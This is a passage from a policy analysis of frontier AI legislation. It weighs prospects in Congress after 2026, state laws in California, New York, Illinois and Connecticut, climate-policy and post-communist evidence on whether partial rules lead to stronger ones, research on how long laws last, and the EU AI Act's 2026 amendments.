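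Schumer's return is a rough test of how much a leader matters. He also led the Senate in 2023, when he made AI a priority but passed no frontier law. In 2027 he will have five more Democratic senators and a Democratic House, but a Republican president. If a law passes this time, the changed circumstances will explain it better than Schumer's leadership, since he led the Senate both times.

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports, according to the National Law Review. Bernie Sanders told McQue he would introduce several AI bills. Some Republicans are interested too. Ted Cruz, the committee's current chairman, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, and a Texas Republican will help lead a new House AI safety caucus of more than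 two dozen members.

Disputes over jurisdiction could still keep this interest from leading to legislation. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic chairs in the House are lobbying against a select committee there. If Leicht is right about the primaries, Congress will have perhaps ten or eleven months to legislate, and a fight over which committee should write the bill could take several of them.

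The president is the harder problem, because Democrats could not override his veto without many Republican votes. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bipartisan AI bill, because a veto would embarrass Vice President JD Vance in the 2028 presidential race. Sanders is also hopeful, and told McQue that Trump is a good politician who "changes his mind every day".

Levin was more pessimistic. He expected Democrats to refuse any bill that broadly overrides state AI laws and Trump to refuse any bill that doesn't. In the war-of-attrition model, this dispute has a high α because one side must lose badly, and such disputes last longest. Swarztrauber suggested overriding state law only on safety testing, which would bring α closer to a half by giving each side part of what it wants. That might make a settlement easier to reach than a surrender by either side.

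### The expected closure in late 2027

Leicht expects the window to close because presidential candidates will want to keep AI as a campaign issue, and a compromise would make it less useful to them. Republicans sceptical of the industry could attack Vance over the administration's record, while left-wing Democrats could use AI against moderates such as Newsom. The National Law Review also expects attention to turn quickly to the 2028 election.

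Hickenlooper sees the same calendar differently, describing the two years before the presidential election as an "audition" in which Democrats must show they can deliver on AI safety. A party that has promised action may want a law to show voters, even if some of its presidential candidates would prefer a fight. A major frontier AI law in the first half of 2028 would be strong evidence against Leicht's third phase.

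| Part of Leicht's forecast | Record to 5 December 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Congress deadlocks before the midterms | It passed no frontier AI law | Correct, but easy to predict |
| Little else happens in policy before then | The president acted several times without Congress | Wrong |
| The election gives no clear verdict on AI | Voters clearly opposed data centres, but polls revealed less about model safety | Mostly correct |
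| A short window opens in early 2027 | Leaders of both parties have expressed interest | Too early to judge |
| Trump signs a bipartisan law | He still says regulation could slow the United States down | Too early to judge |
| Primaries close the window in late 2027 | Presidential candidates have not yet begun the primaries | Too early to judge |

### Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Doug Fiefia

Three state legislators sponsored broadly similar frontier AI bills in very different states. Wiener's SB 53 became law in California and Bores's RAISE Act became law in New York, but Fiefia's bill died in Utah.

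There is a fairly strong case that Wiener helped cause California's frontier AI law. He introduced a second bill within a year of the first one's veto, when many legislators would have moved on to something easier, and other states then used his law as a model. But the governor's expert group had given the lighter second bill some support, and Newsom had to sign it. New York passed a similar law with a different sponsor. California would probably have regulated frontier AI eventually without Wiener, but perhaps not in 2025.

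Wiener can now try the same thing in Washington. He defeated fellow Democrat Connie Chan for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is leaving, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*. Pelosi had opposed his first bill. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects several new members to adapt their state laws into federal bills, including Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's broad AI law of 2024. Wiener will know the subject better than most of his colleagues, but as a first-term member he will not control committee agendas or the House floor.

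On 23 June 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress to Micah Lasher by 4.1 percentage points. The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) reported that groups with an interest in AI spent $26 million. Think Big spent millions of dollars against Bores, while a group affiliated with a network that received $40 million from Anthropic supported him.

Leicht had predicted that Bores would probably lose and that Leading the Future would get a visible victory. The result is poor evidence that sponsoring AI rules is dangerous for a politician, though politicians might read it that way. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher and Bores were competing in a crowded field that included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. There were large sums on both sides and the result was close, so nobody can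 tell whether Bores's position on AI policy lost him votes or won him some.

Fiefia's experience suggests that sponsoring an AI bill doesn't have to end a political career, even in a Republican state. His bill used almost the same thresholds and reporting deadline as SB 53, and it passed a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. On the same day Bores lost, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he will join that chamber in 2027.

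All three sponsors were committed and had a usable draft, so neither quality explains why only Fiefia failed. The most likely explanation is that people with the power to block the bill listened to the White House. A capable sponsor probably affects when a state acts and what the law contains, but can't do much without the consent of those who control the votes.

The midterms may therefore matter more in the states than in Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues, and sponsors there will face fewer opponents who can block a bill. In the results on deficits, unified governments also reduced them by nearly twice as much as divided ones did.

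### President Trump

Trump is the clearest case of a leader affecting policy, because he changed it several times while Congress stayed the same. The White House opposed even Utah's modest bill in February, considered mandatory safety checks after Mythos appeared in April, and settled in June for the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409.

Brief restrictions on Mythos and OpenAI's model followed. The administration cut off access to Mythos through export controls, an existing power to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. By September, Trump was again warning that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China.

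No election or new statute came between these decisions, so neither can explain them. Any president might have acted after learning what Mythos could do, but that doesn't explain why policy changed direction twice in a month. Biden had less evidence of danger in 2023 and still imposed binding reporting duties, while Trump's first response to stronger evidence was a voluntary scheme. This suggests that the leader had a large influence on the kind of rule, even if alarm about Mythos explains the timing.

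Trump's freedom to act alone has mixed consequences for supporters of regulation. It let the government respond in days to a model that Congress would have taken months to discuss. But companies could not predict the restrictions, and neither Trump nor a successor has to use the same powers next time. An administration that can already restrict models at will may also see less need for a law requiring it to do so in specific circumstances.

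However, a law that Trump signed might last longer than one that Democrats passed over his objections. Abiad and Mody's explanation for left-wing financial reforms would apply here, since an AI safety law he signed would be hard to dismiss as Democratic ideology. Republicans in later Congresses might also be less eager to repeal it. This is speculative, but it gives Democrats a reason to value his signature beyond the votes it would save them.

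### Canada's AI bill

A leader's departure can also close a window. Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law for businesses. The act would have set duties for "high-impact" AI systems but left most of the details to later regulations. Critics objected to how vague it was, and in late 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have covered general-purpose models.

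A House of Commons committee was still working on the bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a successor. Parliament's session ended the same day, which killed the government's unfinished bills. Trudeau's reasons for leaving, poor polls and a revolt among his own legislators, were unrelated to AI.

Combining AI and privacy in one bill probably slowed it, because the committee had to deal with critics of each part. Trudeau's party also lacked a majority, so it could not force the bill through. A short, separate AI law might have passed in the two and a half years available, though the disagreement over what to regulate would have remained. Canadian lawmakers also had reason to hurry because a prime minister can end a session with little warning, whereas members of the US Congress know the exact date on which their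 bills will lapse.

Trudeau's party won the next election under Mark Carney, but the new AI minister put more emphasis on helping the industry grow and said the government would not bring back the old bill in full. Since the same party stayed in power, this is better evidence of a leader's influence than most changes of government. It is not conclusive, because Trump returned to office in the same month that Trudeau announced his resignation, and American trade pressure gave any Canadian leader new reasons to put growth first.

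## Whether partial rules lead to stronger ones

The value of a partial rule depends partly on how it affects later legislation. Supporters hope for a ratchet, in which each rule makes a stricter one easier to pass and harder to reverse. Critics expect the partial rule to become permanent. Frontier AI laws are too recent to settle the question by themselves, but climate policy and economic reform have longer records.

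### How a first rule affects the next one

A first rule can create supporters for a stricter one. *Step by Step* (2024), a post on the climate law blog Legal Planet, recommends subsidies that lead companies to make long-term investments in clean energy, because the companies will then support climate policy to protect those investments. It favours concentrating the money in particular industries, since small sums for many recipients rarely produce investments big enough to change an interest group's position.

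A first rule can also make a stricter one cheaper to comply with. Companies that have to test their models, for example, will look for less expensive ways to do it, and the next law can then require more testing at the same cost. Officials also learn how the industry works and which duties companies can evade.

A partial rule can also make a stricter one harder to pass. A weak law may use up the political pressure for anything more, as supporters of a comprehensive law fear. Companies that do well under the first rule may defend it against a stronger replacement. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020) note in *Starting low, reaching high?* that a policy with costs concentrated on powerful groups can make them fight harder.

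All of these effects can occur at once, so the useful question is which ones are strongest in a given case.

### Evidence from climate policy

Most economists think the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gas emissions is a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for each ton through a tax or tradable permits. Governments have usually started with subsidies, efficiency standards and other measures that cost voters less visibly. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, argue that these weaker policies can prepare the way for stricter ones by lowering four kinds of barrier:

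- Cost: clean technology is expensive at first.
- Distribution: established industries would lose money, and few companies would gain.
- Institutions: agencies lack the skill, legal powers or public trust to run a strict policy.
- Free riding: polluters can move to places with weaker rules.

The highest barrier at any given time limits how strict a policy a government can adopt. Lowering that barrier allows stricter policy until another barrier becomes the limit.

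Pahle and colleagues took their examples from Germany and California. Their co-author Dallas Burtraw says in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* that early renewable energy policies did not seem very significant at first, but helped build a lobby for climate policy in general. He also points to the California Air Resources Board, which dates from the 1960s. The expertise and trust it gained from managing air quality later helped it run the state's carbon market.

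These are two of the world's most advanced places on climate policy, so they show that a ratchet is possible but not how often one occurs. The study by Leipprand and colleagues has a similar limit, because they chose two cases where a ratchet was especially likely, the EU's carbon market and its renewable energy law. They used documents and interviews with 19 experts. The 2003 law that created the carbon market let each country set its own cap and made governments give away almost all permits. Leipprand and colleagues concluded that early choices helped make later policy stricter. The helpful choices included ways to control costs, compensation for reluctant parties, and the option of moving decisions from national governments to the EU.

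Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) ran a broader test on the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* reports a consistent pattern of policy sequences ending in a carbon price. Their longer working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), explains the method. They sorted climate policies into eight types, including subsidies, regulations, voluntary agreements and carbon prices, and compared the order in which countries adopted them. In 12 of the 15 countries that had a national carbon price by 2020, pricing tended to come after all seven other types. If the order were random, pricing would come last in only about two of the 15.

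Linsenmeier and colleagues also measured each country's existing climate policy by counting how many of 48 possible combinations of policy type and economic sector it had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations, on average, than countries that did not. Adopters with more existing policies also tended to start with a higher price, although that result depended more on individual countries.

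The sample of 15 countries is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because five of them got their carbon price from the same EU decision in 2003 and so are not independent cases. Linsenmeier and colleagues also had to leave out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because of incomplete data. These countries were among the first to price carbon and might have followed a different order. Some of the largest emitters had adopted many other climate policies by 2020 but still had no national carbon price.

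Pace is another problem with applying this record to AI. The average gap between a country's earlier policies and its carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to 18 in Canada. If a frontier AI rule took 18 years to produce a stronger one, the stronger rule would arrive long after the dangerous systems that some people expect this decade.

### Swiss voters and the carbon tax

The climate research above mostly concerns governments and interest groups, but Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023) studied voters in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*. In June 2021, around the time of a national referendum on a stricter climate law, they asked 1,511 Swiss voters to rate pairs of policy packages on a five-point scale. Each package combined taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights with an emissions target and a plan for spending the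 revenue, all chosen at random.

Montfort and colleagues also asked respondents whether existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them personally. Among those who reported no influence, average support fell from 3.04 with no petrol tax to 2.66 with the highest one, compared with a drop from 3.16 to 3.09 among those who reported some influence. This fits the idea that people who have benefited from an earlier policy are less opposed to a costly one.

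However, Montfort and colleagues could randomise only the contents of the packages, not people's experience of earlier policies, and they describe their main results as correlations. People who already cared about the climate might have been more likely both to respond to subsidies and to accept taxes. Montfort and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the link was strongest among right-wing voters. But right-wing voters who say climate subsidies changed their behaviour may be unusual in other ways.

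A second measure supports the theory less than it first appears to. Montfort and colleagues compared people living near many electric-car charging stations with people who had none in their municipality. As the petrol tax rose, support fell less steeply among those near chargers. But at the highest tax, the two groups gave almost the same rating, 2.89 and 2.86. The slopes differed mostly because people near chargers were less keen on packages with no petrol tax.

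The referendum result counted against the idea that partial rules lead to stronger ones. After years of subsidies, 51.6 per cent of voters rejected the law, whose most disputed part was a carbon price on motor fuel. The government went back to subsidies, and 59.1 per cent of voters approved a new law based on them in 2023.

### Why a strong rule after a weak one proves little

If public concern about a problem rises every year, and legislators pass each proposal once concern outweighs the opposition to it, weak rules will pass first because they face less opposition. Stronger rules will follow even if the weak ones had no effect on anyone, so the record will look the same as if the weak rules had led to the stronger ones.

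A plan for a strong policy can also lead a government to adopt a weak one first. Linsenmeier and colleagues point out that a government already planning a carbon price might adopt subsidies to prepare for it. This sequencing might still be useful, but it would not show that a weak rule can lead a reluctant government to a strong one.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work on Germany and California, sets a standard of proof: researchers should show that a particular barrier existed, explain exactly how the earlier policy helped overcome it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues admit that this is very hard. They also warn that a deliberately flawed first policy could lock a government into a bad path.

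Research has still not resolved the problem. The political scientist Jessica Green, who modelled the effects of introducing subsidies first, wrote in January 2026 that little is known about how that order affects later policy (University of Toronto, *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, 2026).

### Offering a weak option next to a strong one

The idea that weak policies reduce pressure for strong ones is easier to test, because researchers can randomly choose who hears about the weak one. Six experiments published in 2019 did this, with a carbon tax as the strong policy and a "nudge" as the weak one. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. This one enrolled households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

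In the first experiment, 70 per cent of participants supported the tax when it was the only policy offered. When they could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, only 55 per cent chose an option that included the tax. In a larger repeat of the experiment, support also fell, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

Support for the carbon tax fell from 45 to 26 per cent when the researchers also offered participants the energy nudge. A general dislike of adopting two policies at once does not seem to explain the drop, because support stayed at about 44 per cent when they instead offered some participants an unrelated nudge that enrolled employees in a pension plan.

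The researchers also found this effect among experts. They surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Seventy-six per cent of those asked about the tax first supported it, compared with 59 per cent of those asked about the nudge first.

In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60 per cent when participants considered the nudge first, but 72 per cent when they also learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions. The information did not significantly change support for the nudge. This suggests that legislators who pass a partial AI rule could limit any loss of support for stronger rules by stating clearly what the partial rule does not do.

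These experiments measured hypothetical choices over a few minutes, so they could not detect effects that take years to develop, such as new industries or falling costs. They also do not contradict the Swiss results, because participants compared a weak policy with a strong one before either had taken effect, whereas the Swiss voters had lived with subsidies for years. An AI disclosure bill resembles the nudge more closely than the subsidies, because lawmakers often consider it as an alternative to stricter rules and most voters will never notice any benefit from it.

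### A model of gradual reform

Economists had a similar argument in the early 1990s, when former communist countries were deciding whether to introduce markets all at once or in stages. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland made the best-known theoretical case for stages in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995). They argued that a first reform lets people learn whether the whole programme is likely to work while it is still easy to reverse.

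Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government wants to free prices and then break up the state monopolies. Together, the two reforms are worth 10 to a typical voter if they succeed and −12 if they fail, whether voters live with the failed reforms or reverse them. Each outcome has a 0.5 chance.

Doing both at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1, so voters reject it.

Now suppose the government frees prices first. This costs voters 1 during the trial and reveals whether the full programme would succeed. They can then break up the monopolies, undo the first reform at a cost of 2, or stop halfway. Stopping halfway is worth −3, because monopolies that can set their own prices will overcharge. After good news voters continue, and after bad news they turn back:

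−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3

Voters accept the gradual programme even though they would have rejected the same two reforms as a package.

The result depends on the first step being informative. If freeing prices revealed nothing, breaking up the monopolies would still be worth −1 on average. Voters would go ahead because turning back or stopping would be worse, but the whole programme would be worth −1 + (−1) = −2, so they would do better never to start.

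The model also depends on the halfway point being unpleasant. Voters in the example continue partly because stopping there would hurt them. An AI disclosure law wouldn't hurt most people and may do some good by itself, so legislators could stop there indefinitely with little complaint. The model therefore supports starting with disclosure as a way to learn, but gives little reason to expect that lawmakers will then pass stronger rules.

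### Early winners in post-communist countries

*Winners Take All* (1998), by the political scientist Joel Hellman, compared economic reforms in post-communist countries and found that the most damaging opposition to further reform came from people who had gained the most from the first reforms. Many economists had expected the main resistance to come from people who lost out at first, such as workers in failing factories.

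For example, factory managers who had become owners could strip their companies' assets while the law was still weak. Bankers profited from unstable finances and opposed efforts to stabilise them. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions and shared in the monopoly profits. These groups wanted neither a return to central planning nor a competitive market, and they used their new wealth to keep the economy between the two.

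In the numerical example, suppose the monopolists gain more from free prices without competition than from any alternative, and can block both the next reform and a return to the old system. Voters then get −1 from the trial and −3 from the partial reform becoming permanent, a total of −4.

Hellman also found that countries tended to reform further when their governments faced more electoral competition and had to share power more widely, because the early winners had less control over those governments. This is surprising if one sees voters as the main obstacle to painful reforms. It suggests that advocates of a gradual approach to AI regulation should pay close attention to who gains from the first law and how much influence those winners have.

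### Who gains from AI disclosure rules

The largest developers are the most obvious early winners. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers already published safety frameworks as standard practice. A law requiring such frameworks adds little burden for these companies and makes less careful competitors publish them too.

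OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for an unofficial national standard. It calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). A company might support a standard like this to help build a stronger one or to prevent a stronger one from replacing it, and we cannot tell from the endorsement alone which is OpenAI's reason.

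Anthropic first supported disclosure rules and has since proposed mandatory outside evaluation, which counts against a simple prediction that developers who gain from early rules will block further ones. A developer that has already invested in testing may also gain from a stricter law if its competitors have to catch up.

The bankers and new owners in Hellman's cases became powerful because the first reforms gave them large profits. AI developers, by contrast, were rich and influential before any frontier law existed, and disclosure does not bring them much money. The greater danger is therefore that a weak law will give existing opponents of stronger rules a respectable position to defend, rather than that it will create new opponents.

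Smaller developers also gain, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers might resist a lower threshold. Officials running a new office are more likely to want extra powers.

Private auditors would welcome a law requiring more audits, but might oppose one that gave the work to government inspectors. Legislators who want to keep government inspection possible may find it easier to give the government a role before private auditing becomes an established industry.

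### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws, and each law appears stricter than the one before. California's SB 53 came first, New York's RAISE Act followed with a faster reporting deadline, and Illinois's SB 315 added audits.

All three laws use the same threshold of 10^26 operations, revenue threshold for large developers and definition of catastrophic risk. All require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger. The table shows where they differ, drawing on the California Legislature's text and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

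| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Deadline for other critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration and fee for large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
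| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after California enacted SB 53, but the state's legislature had passed a considerably stronger version before then, in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have covered some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

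Governor Kathy Hochul then used California's law, SB 53, to weaken New York's RAISE Act. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of California's wording, dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Hochul's official explanation was that the original bill was too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

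SB 53 is the clearest American example of a partial rule blocking a stronger one. CSIS suggests that the final version had a "lock-in effect", after which the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had described the law as a blueprint and encouraged other states to copy it. But Hochul might have vetoed New York's original RAISE Act if SB 53 had not existed, in which case SB 53 allowed a weaker version to become law.

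The compromise also improved on California's law in some ways. Bores kept the 72-hour deadline, and large developers will pay for a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements itself, so New York's law could become stricter without new legislation.

Illinois provides better evidence that partial rules lead to stronger ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as closely following the definitions, thresholds and structure of the earlier California and New York laws, and the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also presents it as modelled on them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that independent verification goes beyond those laws. The auditor mainly checks whether a developer is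 following its published framework, so the audit builds directly on the disclosure duty. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026).

The case is still incomplete by the standard of Pahle and colleagues, though. There was clearly a barrier to mandatory audits, since legislators in both California and New York had dropped them. SB 53 may have helped overcome it by settling the definitions and making an audit seem like a modest addition to a familiar law. But SB 53 had been in force for less than five months when Illinois legislators voted on 27 May 2026, too little time for it to produce much evidence or many trained auditors. The vote also came only weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos, which could have made legislators willing to go further regardless of what California had done.

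Leipprand and colleagues suggest judging a policy's strictness by its aims, its scope and how well its design ensures results. New York mostly copied California's SB 53, while Illinois copied it in SB 315 and made an important addition. By these criteria, Illinois strengthened only the design. SB 315 covers the same developers and disasters as SB 53, and none of the three laws stops a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous.

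Illinois legislators also tried to protect the audit requirement. A developer can satisfy the state's rules by following equivalent federal ones, but only if these include independent audits. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report to legislators every year and recommend changes to the law. These reports could provide the evidence for a stricter law to replace this one, but legislators may ignore them.

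### Connecticut's narrower approach

Connecticut's experience supports starting small for a different reason, which is that narrow bills may be easier to pass. After twice failing to pass a comprehensive AI bill, State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, planned to focus in 2026 on employers' use of AI in hiring and other decisions. "Those are the ones that we can get now," he said of these protections in Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26* (2025). An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the outlet that legislators in general were moving towards narrower bills.

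CSIS reports that Connecticut enacted a scheme in 2026 for independent organisations to verify AI systems, and that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, took up the same model. An idea from one state's law can therefore spread to a federal proposal within months.

In Connecticut, broad bills failed before a narrower law passed, so the state has not followed the pattern of partial rules leading to stronger ones. Its experience shows that a narrower bill can succeed where a comprehensive one has failed, but it is too early to tell whether the law will lead to a broader one. The failed bills may have helped the narrower one pass by giving legislators two years to learn the subject.

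### China's separate rules

China has regulated AI through a series of separate rules for longer than any American state. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022, for deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and for generative AI in August 2023. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. China has no general AI law. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft of one, but the 2025 plan did not.

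China's later rules built on its earlier ones. The 2022 rules created a registry where companies had to file details of algorithms that could influence public opinion. The generative AI rules then required companies to file many public chatbots in the same registry and complete a security assessment. In practice, companies came to need official clearance before launching these products, so China moved from filing requirements to something close to licensing in about a year and a half.

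China's rules built on one another faster than any in the United States, and the regulator's existing staff and procedures probably helped. But the Cyberspace Administration did not have to win a legislative vote for each new rule, so the Chinese record provides little evidence on whether a first law makes a second one easier to pass. Its rules also focus mainly on the content AI systems produce, and much less on catastrophic risks.

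Not every step made the rules stricter. The draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version required them only to take effective measures to improve it, and exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public.

The general law may be missing because the partial rules already covered the government's most urgent concerns, so officials had less reason to negotiate a comprehensive one. They may equally have dropped it because they did not want to slow an industry competing with American companies.

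## Whether comprehensive laws survive after the window closes

Passing a comprehensive law does not guarantee that companies will ever have to follow all of it. A law can lose force in several ways:

- Repeal: a later government removes the rules, as Trump did with Biden's executive order.
- Delay: the duties remain in the law but start later than planned.
- Narrowing: the law covers fewer companies or asks less of them. Congress did this to Dodd-Frank when it raised the asset threshold for close bank supervision.
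- Survival on paper: the duties apply, but nobody has the staff or the will to enforce them.

Survival only on paper is the hardest of these outcomes to detect. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 45 US federal AI requirements, fewer than 40 per cent of which could be verified as implemented from public records. Agencies may have carried out some of the others without publishing anything about it.

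### What happens to American laws after enactment

Most research on Congress concerns how laws pass, not what happens to them afterward. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified coalitions, which could entrench the policies they wanted. A law that Congress soon amends has not necessarily failed, because amendments can strengthen laws as well as weaken them, and supporters of partial rules are counting on Congress to strengthen those rules later.

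A follow-up project, whose final report is on the research-grant database Grantome, found that laws lasted longer when one party controlled the government at enactment and when the House and Senate were ideologically similar. Less divisive and less complex laws also lasted longer. The complexity finding is the closest this research comes to testing whether broad laws are less likely to last, and it suggests that they are. But complexity is an imperfect measure of breadth, since a broad law can be simple, and the report doesn't give the size of the effect.

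The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a programme was in more danger when the party make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that programmes in their study had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of changing form or dying in each of their first ten years. At that rate, only about 60 to 66 per cent would survive the decade in their original form.

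Jordan Ragusa found a similar period of heightened repeal risk for landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006. According to the political science blog Good Authority, he counted a repeal whenever Congress removed at least one major provision. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010) reports that the risk rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily.

Ragusa and Birkhead's later study, *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), covers a much longer period and catalogues 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeals became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart. They were especially common when a united party won the majority after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in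 the 1994 elections.

The hurdles that make a federal AI law hard to pass would therefore also help protect it. But the research findings conflict on how durable a law passed in 2027 would be. Democratic control of both chambers should help it last, but laws passed under divided government, as this one would be, tend to be less durable. Winning Republican votes should help the law survive by making it less divisive, but hurt its chances by making the coalition behind it more diverse, and none of the studies shows which effect is larger.

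### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* compares reforms that lasted with others that Congress reversed or wore down. The cases include taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading and government purchasing. According to a summary from Brown University, the lasting reforms broke up the existing network of agencies and interest groups. In airline deregulation, for example, Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and new airlines built their businesses around the freedom to set their own.

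A 1988 reform of Medicare, the American health programme for older people, raised their premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later. Their protests led to its repeal, according to The Business of Government. Patashnik argues that reformers need a strategy for keeping political support as well as one for administering the programme.

A frontier AI law also has immediate costs and delayed benefits, but it is less likely to provoke a popular revolt because the direct costs fall on a few companies instead of millions of voters. But those companies are rich and organised, and most AI safety laws would leave the industry's structure largely unchanged. Such a law might become harder to repeal if insurers or large customers began to rely on the audits it requires.

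### The European Union's late addition to the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by how it was used. The strictest ordinary duties applied to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. General-purpose models had no rules of their own. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify" the bill in 2023, as CSIS puts it.

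The addition nearly failed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, but negotiators agreed on binding duties the following month. All developers would have to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models would also have to assess and reduce risks to society at large.

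The EU's experience is a good argument for having a comprehensive bill in progress. About a year after ChatGPT's release, the EU wrote a new technology into the AI Act, which was already under negotiation. A separate law would have needed a new proposal from the Commission, and the AI Act took more than three years to pass.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The table shows the main dates, based on Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the EU's 2026 changes.

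| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
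| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

### What the simplification package changed

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. The European Parliament approved them in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

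The package delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for products by 12. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), its final text, also narrowed the Act:

- A feature no longer counts as a safety component if it only assists users or improves performance, which takes some products out of the high-risk category.
- Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.
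- Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding.

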